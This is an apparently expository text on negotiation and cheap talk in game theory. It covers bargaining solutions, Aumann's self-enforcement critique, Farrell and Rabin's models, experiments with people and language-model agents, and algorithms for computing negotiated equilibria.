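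A simple investment problem shows why it matters whether players bargain before or after investing. One player can spend 4 on a project that will earn 6, but can collect the money only if the other player cooperates. Once the first player has spent the 4, it is gone whether or not they agree, so equal bargaining over the 6 gives each of them 3. The investor would lose 1 overall, so without an earlier agreement it would not invest, and both players would get 0. If they can sign a binding agreement before the investment, they can agree that the investor will receive 5 of the 6, which splits the net gain of 2 equally.

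All but the smallest games have too many positions to examine them all. De Jonge and Zhang therefore adapted Monte Carlo tree search, a method used in game-playing programs that estimates the value of a move by simulating many continuations of the game, concentrating on the moves that have done well so far. Their version, Monte Carlo Negotiation Search, evaluates possible agreements as well as moves. It needs only the rules of the game, written in a standard format called Game Description Language, and no strategy designed for that particular game.

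In the experiments, the algorithm did much better than players that could not negotiate, and its results came close to those the Negotiation Value prescribes. The first finding is expected in games where separate play wastes a lot. The second is more informative because it suggests that agents with limited computing power can approximate the solution without a complete calculation. However, both sides must evaluate agreements well enough to find one they will both sign, and the method assumes that something enforces the agreement.

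### When the players do not know each other's payoffs

Every model in this section so far assumes that the players know each other's payoffs. If they don't, each has a reason to misstate how much it wants an agreement, and they fail to reach some good agreements even when contracts are perfectly enforceable.

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved this for trade between two people in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983). A seller owns an item worth c to him and v to a buyer, and each knows only their own value. The item could also be a concession in a base game, such as the right to cross the single-lane bridge first, if one driver already holds that right and the other wants to buy it.

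Suppose v and c are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, independently of the other. Ideally, the buyer and seller would trade whenever v is greater than c. They would then trade half the time, with an average gain of 1/6, counting cases without trade as zero.

Getting both people to be honest is expensive. One way is for a broker to charge the buyer the value that the seller reports and pay the seller the value that the buyer reports. Neither can then improve the price by lying, but the broker loses v − c on every trade. The average loss is 1/6, which equals the entire gain from trade. If both people are free to stay out, no other scheme that always produces the ideal trades needs a smaller subsidy. It follows that no voluntary scheme can achieve every worthwhile trade without outside money, which is the theorem.

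Without a subsidy, the best they can do is trade only when v exceeds c by at least 1/4. The average gain is then 9/64 instead of 1/6, or about 84% of the ideal. The share of cases that end in trade falls much further, from 50% to about 28%, because the lost trades are the ones with the smallest gains.

A simple procedure that Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson analysed can reach this limit. The buyer and the seller each write down a price. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the price halfway between the two. In one equilibrium, a buyer with value v writes 2v/3 + 1/12 and a seller with value c writes 2c/3 + 1/4. A buyer with a value of 0.6 then writes about 0.48, and a seller with a value of 0.4 writes about 0.52, so they don't trade, although both would have gained at a price of 0.5. The procedure has other equilibria, including one where the buyer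 always writes 0 and the seller always writes 1, so they never trade.

The theorem applies only when there is doubt about whether a trade is worthwhile. If everyone knows that the buyer's value is above 0.6 and the seller's is below 0.4, the two can fix the price at 0.5 in advance and always trade. Agents that could prove their values to each other would also avoid the limit, though an agent that has revealed the most its principal would pay may find it hard to get a lower price.

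## Agreements that nothing enforces

Most of the agreements in the previous section relied on a contract or procedure that the players could not escape. Without one, the players have only cheap talk, and each will do whatever suits it best when it acts. This rules out most joint strategies. Suppose both drivers in Chicken promise to swerve. A driver who trusts the other's promise gets 3 by swerving and 5 by daring, so the more the drivers trust the agreement, the more they want to break it. The prisoners' promise to cooperate fails in the same way.

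An agreement that nothing enforces can survive only if it is a Nash equilibrium, or a correlated equilibrium if the players share a correlating device. Even an equilibrium agreement may fail, because each party wants to keep it only if it expects the others to, and the talks have to create that expectation.

### A promise that carries no information

In the Stag Hunt, each player wants to keep an agreement to hunt the stag as long as it trusts the other to do so. Yet Aumann argued in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) that a promise to hunt the stag should persuade nobody. Suppose the row player promises to hunt the stag. If it means to keep the promise, it wants to be believed, because it gets 5 if both players hunt the stag and 0 if it does so alone. If it secretly plans to hunt hares, it still wants to be believed, because it gets 4 if the column player hunts the stag and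 only 2 if both hunt hares. The row player would make the same promise either way, so the column player learns nothing from it.

Aumann concluded that such an agreement "conveys no information about what the players will do". Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, quotes Harsanyi as saying that this argument turned him towards risk dominance.

The objection depends on a hare hunter doing better when the other hunter goes for the stag. If hunting hares always yielded 2, a hunter who planned to catch them would gain nothing by lying. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, distinguish two properties of messages. A message is self-committing if the speaker would want to act on it once the listener believed it. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true.

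| Message | Self-committing | Self-signalling |
|---|---|---|
| "I will cooperate" (Prisoner's Dilemma) | No | No |
| "I will hunt the stag" (Stag Hunt) | Yes | No |
| "I will dare" (Chicken) | Yes | No |
| "I will go to Bach" (Bach or Stravinsky) | Yes | Yes |

Aumann's argument also applies to Chicken. Each driver wants the other to swerve, even if planning to swerve too, so either might announce "I will dare". In Bach or Stravinsky, by contrast, a friend who plans to go to Stravinsky wants company there and has no reason to say "Bach".

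Farrell and Rabin find Aumann's argument strong but suspect that talking would still lead both hunters to hunt the stag. If a hunter promises to hunt the stag and expects the other to believe it, it does best to keep the promise, since the stag then yields 5 and hares yield 4. The other hunter can work this out, and so has a reason to believe the promise. Charness points out that both arguments are consistent, and that which one applies depends on what the players believe about each other.

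In 1988, Farrell suggested that Aumann's criticism is compelling if a player chooses its move before deciding what to say, but less clearly so if it speaks first, because its words may change what it wants to do. Even a slight dislike of lying could also make the promise credible.

A more general doubt about cheap talk is that ignoring it is always consistent with equilibrium. If the listener pays no attention, the speaker may as well say anything, and if the speaker says just anything, the listener is right to pay no attention. Farrell and Rabin call this a "babbling" equilibrium. They find it absurd when the players share a language and the speaker has no reason to lie, because people start from the usual meaning of words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. But an equilibrium could also use "swordfish" and "sauerkraut" for two ordinary messages, if both sides understood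 the code. Two agents that have each learned a code by training with their own copies could therefore fail to understand each other, even if both were trying to communicate honestly.

### What people do after a promise

Charness tested Aumann's argument on 252 people in Barcelona. In each of ten rounds, one member of a pair wrote down which action they intended to take, the other read the message, and then both chose. The game was a Stag Hunt with Aumann's payoff structure. If both took the risky action, they got 90 each, and if both played safe, they got 70 each. If only one played safe, that person got 80.

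Speakers announced the risky action 95% of the time. After this announcement, speakers and listeners each took it 94% of the time. Overall, both players took it in 86% of cases, compared with 13% to 21% without messages. When speakers had to choose their action before writing the message, behaviour was less predictable and closer to what Aumann's argument implies, as Farrell had suggested.

These people were not simply keeping their word. When Charness had other people play a Prisoner's Dilemma, speakers promised cooperation 79% of the time but kept only 12% of those promises, and few listeners trusted them. A promise therefore helped when the speaker would want to keep it if the listener believed it, even though a liar would have made the same promise.

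Talk helped less in other experiments. Charness describes one by Kenneth Clark and colleagues in which both players of a similar game sent messages. They announced the risky action 81% of the time but took it only 42% of the time, compared with 19% without messages. Even when both had announced it, they took it only half the time. As Aumann's argument predicts, they followed through more often, 96% of the time, in a comparison game where a player who played safe had nothing to gain by misleading the other.

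A difference in risk does not explain why the two experiments disagree. In both the riskiest of Charness's three versions and the Clark experiment, the payoffs mean that a player should take the risk only if at least 7/8 sure that the other will. An obvious difference is that only one player spoke in Charness's experiment, while both did in Clark's. It is unclear whether this explains the gap, because two-way messages worked better than one-way messages in a 1992 experiment by Russell Cooper and colleagues on the comparison game. Pairs reached the efficient outcome 90% of the time with two-way messages, 53% with one-way messages and never without messages.

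### Announcing a favourite

In Bach or Stravinsky, neither friend has a reason to lie, but each has a reason to announce the concert they prefer. *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell, 1987) studies this problem for firms deciding whether to enter a market with room for only one of them.

1. Both friends announce a concert at the same moment.
2. If they name the same concert, they both go there.
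3. If they name different concerts, they fall back on the mixed equilibrium, in which they meet 48% of the time and each expects 1.2.

Suppose each friend insists on his or her favourite with probability q and otherwise gives way. A friend who insists gets 3 if the other gives way and an average of 1.2 if the other insists, so the expected payoff is 3(1 − q) + 1.2q. A friend who gives way gets 2 if the other insists and an average of 1.2 if the other gives way, so the expected payoff is 2q + 1.2(1 − q). The friends are willing to randomise only if the two expected payoffs are equal, so q = 9/13, or about 69%.

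The announcements then match 43% of the time. Both friends insist 48% of the time, and both give way the other 9%. The friends sometimes meet by luck after a clash, so they meet about 70% of the time overall, and each expects a payoff of about 1.75.

The agents can also try again after a clash. With two rounds of announcements, a clash in the first round leads to the one-round game, so the value of that clash rises from 1.2 to 1.75. The same calculation gives the results for longer talks.

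| Rounds of announcements | Chance that each friend insists in the first round | How often they meet | Expected payoff for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 48% | 1.20 |
| One | 69% | 70.2% | 1.75 |
| Two | 84% | 78.4% | 1.96 |
| Three | 96% | 79.9% | 1.998 |
| Limit | 100% | 80% | 2 |

Each extra round makes a clash less damaging, so the friends become more stubborn at the start, which limits what longer talks can achieve. A friend who gives way gets at most 2, and since both are sometimes willing to give way, neither can expect more than 2 from the talks. When they meet, their average payoff is 2.5, so they can't meet more than 2/2.5 = 80% of the time.

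Farrell found that cheap talk cannot achieve complete coordination in this kind of equilibrium with even a small conflict of interest, but a small conflict causes only a small loss. If each friend got 2.9 instead of 2 from the other's favourite concert, the limit would be about 98%.

These results assume that nothing distinguishes the friends and that both therefore follow the same plan. If only one of them can speak, that friend names the outcome they prefer, and the other does best to follow. Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1989) tested this with people playing a symmetric version of the game and found that one-way messages worked best. Two-way messages also helped but led to more conflict. In the 1992 Stag Hunt experiment, by contrast, two-way messages worked better, perhaps because each hunter needed reassurance from the other and neither had to give anything up.

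When players make offers simultaneously, patience can lead to worse outcomes, even if matching offers settle the matter. *Simultaneous Offers and the Inefficiency of Bargaining* (Dekel, 1990) studies two players who have two rounds to make compatible demands. If the players are sufficiently patient, only inefficient outcomes pass a strict test of which equilibria are plausible. Rejecting an efficient division in the first round is tempting because it shows that a player intends to be tough in the second. Dekel suggests that the model fits negotiators who arrive with fixed offers and must consult their principals before changing them.

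### What long talks can guarantee

Farrell singled out one equilibrium of the talks. In 1994, Matthew Rabin asked what players could count on in a wider range of equilibria. In his model, the players repeatedly propose equilibria of the base game to each other, and if their proposals match, they play that equilibrium. A negotiated equilibrium is, roughly, an equilibrium of the talks and the base game together in which the players use language this way.

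Rabin showed that if the talks can last long enough, each player expects at least its payoff in the efficient Nash equilibrium that is worst for it. A Nash equilibrium is efficient here if no other Nash equilibrium of the base game is better for one player and worse for none. The two players' payoffs in their worst efficient equilibria form a pair called the Pareto meet minimum.

| Game | Efficient equilibria (payoffs) | Pareto meet minimum | Security levels |
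|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | (5, 5) | (5, 5) | 2, 2 |
| Symmetric Bach or Stravinsky | (3, 2) and (2, 3) | (2, 2) | 1.2, 1.2 |
| Asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky | (4, 1) and (2, 2) | (2, 1) | 1.33, 0.67 |
| Chicken | (5, 1), (1, 5) and (2.67, 2.67) | (1, 1) | 1, 1 |

Intuitively, a player can always offer the other player's favourite equilibrium, which the other has no reason to refuse. In symmetric Bach or Stravinsky, the player who makes this offer gets 2, which is also the limit in Farrell's model. The guarantee is most valuable in the Stag Hunt, where it ensures that the hunters go for the stag. In Chicken it adds nothing, because a driver could get 1 without talking.

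The guarantee sets a minimum for each player's expected payoff but does not ensure an efficient outcome. In the limit of Farrell's model, the friends get exactly the Pareto meet minimum and still miss each other one time in five.

The guarantee also fails if the talks are too short. After one round of announcements, each friend expects only 1.75. More seriously, the players have to predict each other's negotiating plans correctly, as they do in any equilibrium. If each friend is confident that the other will give way in the last round, both insist to the end, like the overconfident drivers in Chicken. If they carry their stubbornness into the game, both get 0. (Programs that can read each other's code can use the Pareto meet minimum as a floor in a different way, which a later section explains.)

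Rabin's result does not resolve Aumann's objection either, because it assumes that players keep an agreement to play an equilibrium. A hunter who doubts that the others will keep the agreement can still prefer to hunt hares, however long the players talk.

### Side deals

When there are more than two players, some of them may also privately agree to depart from what everyone agreed. In 1987, Douglas Bernheim, Bezalel Peleg and Michael Whinston proposed a test for this, called coalition-proofness. An agreement passes if no group of players, from a single player to all of them, can switch to a side deal that every member prefers and that is itself safe from further side deals within the group.

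The Prisoner's Dilemma shows why a side deal must also be one that nobody in it would want to break. Both prisoners would prefer to switch from mutual defection to mutual cooperation, but each would then defect. The switch therefore doesn't count, and mutual defection passes the test. In the Stag Hunt, both hunters can switch from hares to the stag and neither then wants to switch back, so hunting hares fails.

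With two players, a Nash equilibrium passes the test unless another equilibrium is better for both. The mixed equilibrium of Bach or Stravinsky therefore fails, but going together to either concert passes, so the test doesn't settle which concert the friends should choose.

With three players, there may be no agreement that is safe from side deals. Suppose three agents each propose a division of 12 units among themselves, and any division that at least two of them propose takes effect. If they all agree on 4 each, no agent can gain by changing its proposal alone. But the first two can secretly agree to take 6 each and leave the third with nothing, and neither then gains by breaking this side deal. Every other division has the same problem, because whenever one agent gets something, the other two share less than 12 and could both gain by dividing the whole 12 between them.

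One objection to the test is that only members of the subgroup can break up a side deal. The third agent in this example could offer 7 units to one of the other agents to abandon the side deal, but such offers don't count under the test. A side deal may therefore count as a threat to an agreement even when the players would expect that deal to collapse.

### Language models that talk before they act

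Experiments with language models show the same contrast between games where players only need to reassure each other and games where they have to settle a dispute. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had groups of four models play a Stag Hunt over several rounds. If all four hunted the stag, each got 10 points. Otherwise, stag hunters got nothing and hare hunters got 3. In one version, each model could send the others a single word before acting.

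In groups of four different models, the rate of cooperation rose from 0% without messages to 96.7% with them. In groups of two pairs, each from the same model family, cooperation rose from 52.2% to 100%. The models included Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3, and the paper reports the same pattern for GPT-4o and o1-preview.

The effect is large, but this game makes it easy for talk to help. Aumann's objection doesn't apply because a hare hunter always gets 3, so an agent that plans to hunt hares gains nothing by luring the others after the stag. The stag is worth hunting if the chance that all three others join in is above 30%, and one word from each was enough to convince the agents that it was.

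In a second game, the agents could contribute tokens to a common pot and then pay to punish each other. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally among the four agents, so an agent got back only 0.4 tokens for each token it contributed. Messages raised contributions from 48% to 71% but lowered the average payoff from 184.4 to 127.5, because other agents exploited and punished those that signalled cooperation. More cooperation after a promise therefore does not always benefit the agents, particularly when they can gain by breaking the promise.

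Exchanging messages helped the models little in Bach or Stravinsky and sometimes made coordination worse. In *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had pairs of agents built on GPT-4o or Llama 4 Maverick play a version in which choosing the same option paid one agent 10 and the other 7. The agents played once or ten times, in English, Arabic or Vietnamese, with instructions to be cooperative or selfish. In some runs, each pair exchanged messages before every round.

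Over ten rounds without messages, the GPT-4o agents went from almost never matching to matching a moderate share of the time. With messages, they improved only slightly and matched less often overall. The Llama agents improved modestly without messages and got slightly worse with them, although in Vietnamese, messages raised their payoffs or left them unchanged.

Farrell's model predicts that, with these payoffs, a single round of announcements would raise coordination from 48% to 71%. The agents could negotiate far more than that model allows, in messages that were often several hundred characters long. Buscemi and colleagues ran each configuration only ten times, and their confidence intervals are wide. The results show no reliable benefit from talk, but they are too uncertain to establish that it does harm.

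In a much larger experiment, *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters in the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken (under the name Snowdrift), the Stag Hunt and Harmony, a game with no conflict of interest. The researchers described each game in six ways, for example as a business or a team problem. For each combination of model, game and description, 100 pairs played ten rounds with messages and 100 without, for a total of 19,200 pairs.

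On average, agents changed their action from one round to the next 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. Messages made agents significantly steadier in 71 of the 96 combinations and less steady in five, all five of which used social or team descriptions.

| Model in the Stag Hunt | Switching without messages | Switching with messages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 93.3% | 10.1% |
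| Granite 3.3 8B | 80.5% | 14.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 16.7% | 11.5% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 25.1% | 24.6% |

Much of the average effect comes from Qwen and Granite. Without messages, more than 80% of the agents using either model changed their action after every round, even in games where one action was always better. Lorè and colleagues suggest that these models may tend not to repeat their most recent answer. If so, messages may have helped partly by disrupting this tendency, which requires no negotiation. When the experimenters replayed Qwen's decisions with unrelated text in place of the partner's message, that text still produced more than half of the immediate reduction in expected switching.

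Steady behaviour is also different from agreement. If one friend always goes to the Bach concert and the other always goes to the Stravinsky, they never change their actions, but they never meet either. If they went together and alternated between the two, they would change every time, but this is the fairest way to share the benefits of meeting. Lorè and colleagues also checked the payoffs, which rose by between 0.4 and 1.0 points per agent per round, so the agents were not just repeating bad choices.

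Their Stag Hunt has the feature that Aumann's objection depends on. However, the pairs played repeatedly without knowing when the game would end, which gave them a reason to keep their promises that players who meet only once lack. The four models are also far smaller than the leading systems of 2026. The results show that messages can make a weak agent's play steadier, but not whether a stronger agent would keep a promise, or exploit someone else's, in a single high-stakes game.

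### Negotiating in imagination

Jennifer Misyak and Nick Chater use the term "virtual bargaining" for talks that the players only imagine. In *Hypothetical Bargaining and Equilibrium Refinement in Non-Cooperative Games*, Radzvilas (2016) describes how a virtual bargainer reasons.

1. It treats every combination of strategies as a possible agreement.
2. It discards any agreement that one player could exploit by deviating alone.
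3. From the rest, it picks the one that the players would choose if they could negotiate openly.
4. It plays its own part, provided it has reason to think that the other player is reasoning in the same way.

For the third step, Misyak and Chater use the largest product of gains, as in the Nash solution. Radzvilas objects that this often fails to predict what people do. In one experiment he discusses, two people each had to choose one of three options, and got nothing unless they chose the same one. The first option paid 6 to one player and 5 to the other, the second reversed those amounts, and the third paid 5 to both. The third had the smallest product, but about 90% of people chose it.

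One explanation is that the two unequal options tie, so people choose the only one that stands out. But in another version, the options paid (5, 6), (6, 5) and (7, 5), and only about a third of people chose the last, which has the largest product of payoffs.

Radzvilas proposes that the players instead look for the agreement in which their sacrifices are most equal. If they know only how each ranks the possible agreements, they count how many better agreements each would give up. If they also know the payoffs, they measure each player's loss as a share of the most it could have gained.

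The two versions can select different agreements. Suppose the possible agreements have payoffs (100, 98), (2, 99) and (1, 100). Players who count the better agreements they give up choose the middle one, since each gives up only one. Players who measure their losses choose the first, where the row player loses nothing and the column player loses 2% of their best payoff. Under the middle one, the row player would lose 98% and the column player 1%.

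The rule of equalising losses correctly predicts the popular choice in the first experiment, where the third option, (5, 5), gives each player one sixth less than its best payoff. But another option, (6, 5), is better for the row player and no worse for the column player, so two people who follow the rule may give up a gain that harms nobody.

The rule also does not settle asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky. At Bach, the column player loses half of its best payoff and the row player loses nothing. These losses are reversed at Stravinsky, so the two concerts tie. In Chicken, the rule selects the mixed equilibrium, where both drivers lose the same share of their best payoff but sometimes crash. Imagined bargainers who cannot see a shared coin have no better equilibrium that treats the drivers equally.

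Language models can sometimes coordinate without communicating when the situation offers a cue. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* with a game called the Bargaining Table. Two players are placed on a nine-by-nine board with several disks of different values. Without talking, each player assigns every disk either to itself or to the other. If they agree about a disk, the player they chose gets its value. If they disagree, each loses a fifth of the disk's value. Every division of the disks is an equilibrium, and the players prefer different ones, but giving each disk to the nearer player is an obvious solution.

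The experimenters matched the choices of two language models, GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B, with choices that students had made in an earlier experiment.

| Model and instructions | Model's average payoff | Human's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 20B, ordinary instructions | 28.47 | 18.81 |
| 120B, ordinary instructions | 28.53 | 32.03 |
| 120B, told to be greedy | 27.32 | 31.51 |
| 120B, told to be cooperative | 29.10 | 32.89 |

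The larger model earned about as much as the smaller one, but its human partner earned far more than the smaller model's did, and it had few disputes over disks. Telling it to be greedy slightly lowered its own payoff. Having the models reason more before answering did not reliably increase either side's payoff.

More reasoning did not help either in a separate set of questions where the only aim was to match the other player's answer. The models sometimes produced long arguments and then picked the first option on the list, even though the experimenters had shuffled the order. People did better than the models on some questions where the obvious answer depended on culture, but asking the models for the most culturally relevant answer closed much of that gap. Models from the same family matched each other more often than models from different families did.

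We cannot tell from these payoffs whether a model imagined a negotiation or only noticed which disks were close. The difference doesn't matter for coordination as long as both players follow the same cue. It matters more in a game such as asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, where the payoff table has nothing like distance and a different agreement can seem obvious to each agent.

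## Computing and learning a negotiated equilibrium

The friends in Bach or Stravinsky can work out all their possible agreements on paper, but two purchasing systems with thousands of possible plans each have to search for an equilibrium worth agreeing on. How hard this search is depends mostly on the kind of agreement they want.

### Why good Nash equilibria are hard to find

In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a two-player game has a Nash equilibrium that gives each player at least some required payoff. This means that a fast method for deciding it would also lead to fast methods for thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm later showed that finding the equilibrium with the highest total payoff is also NP-hard, even in symmetric games. Unless those other problems have fast solutions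 too, no fast method can guarantee, for every game, an equilibrium whose total payoff is at least some fixed fraction of the highest possible.

A simple way to search for the best equilibrium is to guess which actions each player uses with positive probability, then use linear programming, a fast and standard technique, to find the best equilibrium that fits the guess, if there is one. The difficulty is the number of possible guesses, which is 1,046,529 for two players with 10 actions each and more than 10¹⁸ with 30 actions each. Practical methods skip most of the guesses, and many games are easier than the worst case. Still, an agent with limited time may have to settle for the best equilibrium it has found so far, and two agents that search separately may settle for different ones.

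### The Nash solution over correlated equilibria

The search is much easier if the players share a correlation device. In Bach or Stravinsky, the three Nash equilibria are isolated points, because the friends randomise separately and a compromise between two equilibria is usually not an equilibrium. With a shared device, any mixture of two correlated equilibria is also a correlated equilibrium, so the set has no gaps, and linear inequalities describe it completely.

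Let x(r, c) be the probability that the device picks row r and column c, and let u₁(r, c) and u₂(r, c) be the players' payoffs there. Their expected payoffs, U₁ and U₂, are the sums of x(r, c)u₁(r, c) and x(r, c)u₂(r, c) over all cells. For a disagreement point (d₁, d₂), the Nash solution over correlated equilibria solves this program:

**Maximise** log(U₁ − d₁) + log(U₂ − d₂), subject to:

- Every x(r, c) is at least 0, and they add up to 1.
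- For every row r and every other row r′, the sum over c of x(r, c)[u₁(r, c) − u₁(r′, c)] is at least 0.
- For every column c and every other column c′, the sum over r of x(r, c)[u₂(r, c) − u₂(r, c′)] is at least 0.

The second condition means that when the device recommends r, the row player cannot gain by switching to r′. The third is the same condition for the column player. The logarithms turn the product of gains into a sum without changing which lottery is best. They also make the objective concave, so a search that keeps improving the objective cannot get stuck at a local maximum that is worse than the best solution. If each player has 30 actions, the program has 900 probabilities and 1,740 incentive conditions, which is a small problem for a computer.

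Aumann's version of Chicken illustrates the program. Let a be the probability that both drivers swerve, b and c the probabilities that only the row or only the column driver dares, and e the probability of a crash. A row driver told to swerve obeys only if 6a + 2c is at least 7a, so a can be at most 2c. Likewise, the column driver obeys only if a is at most 2b. Together these conditions mean that a is at most b + c, and therefore at most 1/2. The drivers' total payoff is 12a + 9(b + c), so it is at most 10.5. Splitting 10.5 equally gives the largest product, so each driver gets the 5.25 reported earlier.

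If a contract binds the players, they can drop both sets of incentive conditions, and the same program finds the best binding agreement.

The program grows quickly with the number of players. Ten players with ten actions each have ten billion joint actions, and the lottery needs a probability for every one.

### Repeated play in place of a device

Players who will meet many times may need neither a device nor a court. Michael Littman and Peter Stone described a polynomial-time method for such games in *A Polynomial-Time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Games* (2005). It covers two players who care about their average payoff over a long series of rounds. When some outcome gives both players more than their security levels, it works as follows:

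1. Compute each player's security level, and the strategy with which the other player can hold it to that level.
2. Find the average payoffs with the largest product of gains over the security levels. The players can always reach them with one joint action or by switching between two.
3. Play those joint actions in a fixed cycle that gives each its proper share of the rounds.
4. If a player departs from the cycle, the other holds it to its security level for long enough to wipe out the gain, and then both return to the cycle.

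In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, the friends alternate between the concerts and get average payoffs of (3, 1.5), the same as they would get by flipping a fair coin. In the Chicken game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and −9, both drivers can swerve every time and get 3 per round. A driver who cheats by daring gets 5 instead of 3 in that round. The other driver then dares for two rounds, which leaves the cheat with at most 1 in each. Cheating therefore brings at most 7 over three rounds, compared with 9 for swerving every time.

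This is fast because the threat of punishment replaces the equilibrium conditions that make the one-shot problem hard. With ten actions each, the players have 100 joint actions and 4,950 pairs of them to check. But if a cheat keeps daring during the punishment, the drivers crash. A few crashes don't affect an infinitely long average, but they may still matter to the agents' principals. The players also need to break ties the same way. For example, the drivers could get 3 each by taking turns to dare, but a driver who followed that plan would look like a cheat to one who expected both to swerve.

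### Routes for two travellers

Some one-shot games have enough structure to make their equilibria easy to list. Shedlezki and Agmon show this for their two travellers, who can get through certain points of a network faster together. With m such points, the travellers could cooperate at up to 2ᵐ subsets of them, but in equilibrium they meet only once and part only once. For each point where they might part, at most one equilibrium is worth considering, because neither traveller arrives earlier in any other equilibrium with the same parting point. The algorithm therefore needs only a few shortest-path calculations for each point, and it returns every undominated equilibrium in pure strategies.

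The travellers then choose a lottery over these equilibria, using one of the four bargaining solutions. This lottery never mixes more than two equilibria. The disagreement point is the time each would take alone. But if one traveller could gain by joining the other's solo route, travelling alone is not an equilibrium, and the two might not do it if talks failed.

Shedlezki and Agmon tested the rules on standard grid maps. In the cases with several equilibria, all four solutions gave nearly the same individual travel times, and these were close to the times under the plan with the lowest total. The gap between the worst equilibrium's total travel time and the best possible total widened sharply once more than half the points allowed cooperation. On these maps, agreeing on a rule mattered much more than which rule the travellers chose. The lopsided payoffs of asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky show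 that this will not hold everywhere.

### A growing pool of strategies

In longer games, the table of payoffs is too large to write down, because each strategy must specify a move for every situation that might arise. A 2017 training method called policy-space response oracles works with a small sample of strategies instead. It produces these strategies, called policies, through reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error.

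1. Each player starts with a single policy, such as random play.
2. Simulated games between the policies collected so far fill in a table of average payoffs.
3. A "meta-strategy solver" assigns probabilities to the policies in this small table.
4. Each player trains a new policy that does as well as it can against opponents drawn with those probabilities, and adds it to its pool.
5. The process repeats from the second step.

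The solver determines which opponents the next policy learns to face. In *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search with Generative Models for Game-Theoretic Opponent Modeling* (2023), Li, Lanctot and colleagues proposed using the Nash bargaining solution as the solver. One version picks the lottery over joint strategies that maximises the product of the players' gains, as if they could sign a binding contract. Others pick the correlated equilibrium with the largest product.

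The contract version maximizes the logarithm of the product in small steps. Li and colleagues prove a bound on its error that shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of steps, so a bound ten times as tight takes about a hundred times as many steps. The proof assumes that every outcome in the table is better for every player than no deal. Bach or Stravinsky with a fallback of (0, 0) breaks this assumption, because friends who go to different concerts also get (0, 0).

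The fourth step also works against the bargaining solution. The solver picks an outcome that is good for both players, but each player then trains a policy to maximize its own payoff against an opponent who plays its part in that outcome. The method can therefore find efficient outcomes without producing a pair of policies that would keep to them.

Li and colleagues first tested the solvers on Colored Trails, a game in which players trade coloured chips to cross a board. Two players each make an offer to a third, who accepts one or neither. The contract version of the Nash solver ended closest to the efficient frontier, 3 points closer than the next best solver, where each unspent chip is worth 10 points. Five of the six best solvers used the Nash bargaining solution.

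### Deal or No Deal with people

The larger test was Deal or No Deal, in which two players divide five to seven books, hats and basketballs. Each player has private values for the items, and the whole collection is worth 10 to each player. They take turns proposing a division, for up to ten turns in total, and both get 0 if they don't agree.

An agent in this game has to bargain without knowing what the other player wants. Li and colleagues trained a neural network to guess the other player's values from the offers so far. The agent samples from these guesses and uses tree search to simulate how the talks might continue. In tests against fixed opponents, the learned guesses started out about as useful as random ones and ended up nearly as useful as exact probabilities, which usually take too much computation to calculate.

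The researchers trained more than 100 agents with this method. They picked four of them, and a simpler agent that had learned by playing against itself, to play against people for real money. The table gives the average scores from 547 games with 129 people.

| Agent | Person's average | Agent's average | Average of both | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple self-play | 5.86 | 6.50 | 6.18 | 38.12 |
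| Competitive 1 | 5.14 | 5.49 | 5.30 | 28.10 |
| Competitive 2 | 6.00 | 5.54 | 5.76 | 33.13 |
| Cooperative | 6.71 | 6.17 | 6.44 | 41.35 |
| Fair | 7.39 | 5.98 | 6.69 | 44.23 |

When people played each other, they averaged 6.93, for a product of about 48. Only the fair agent came close to the human average for both sides, and it did so by leaving its partner with 1.41 more than it kept. The simple self-play agent earned more for itself, so a company choosing an agent to represent it might prefer that one, even though the fair agent created more value overall.

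None of the five agents used the Nash solver, so these results are weaker evidence for it than they may seem. The cooperative and fair agents instead used the product of payoffs as the objective of their tree search. The fair agent's solver picked a correlated equilibrium by another criterion, and the cooperative agent's solver gave every policy equal weight. The experiment supports using the product as a goal for planning, but the evidence for the Nash solver comes from Colored Trails and other games between programs.

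Conventions may also have contributed. The cooperative agent's product fell from 44.51 in games among agents to 41.35 with people. Li and colleagues suggest that the agent had adapted too closely to habits that only other agents shared.

### Learning what to propose and when to commit

Deal or No Deal has binding offers in its rules. Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, add binding agreements to games that lack them. In what they call a Markov Commitment Game, each time step has three stages:

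1. Each agent proposes an action for itself.
2. The agents see all the proposals, and each decides whether to commit to the joint plan.
3. If everyone commits, they carry out the plan. If anyone refuses, each agent chooses its action freely.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both agents can propose cooperation and commit only if the other has proposed it too. If one agent proposes defection instead, the other refuses to commit, both defect, and the first agent gets 1 instead of 3. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, though mutual defection still is too, as in Gavan's model.

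Each agent learns one policy for proposals, one for commitments and one for acting without an agreement. The training method, differentiable commitment learning, adjusts each policy in the direction that raises the agent's own expected return. An agent calculates how changing its proposal would affect the others' willingness to commit, and how that would affect its own return, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning would treat the other agents as part of the environment. For this calculation, the agent needs access to the others' commitment policies or, in a decentralised version, estimates of them.

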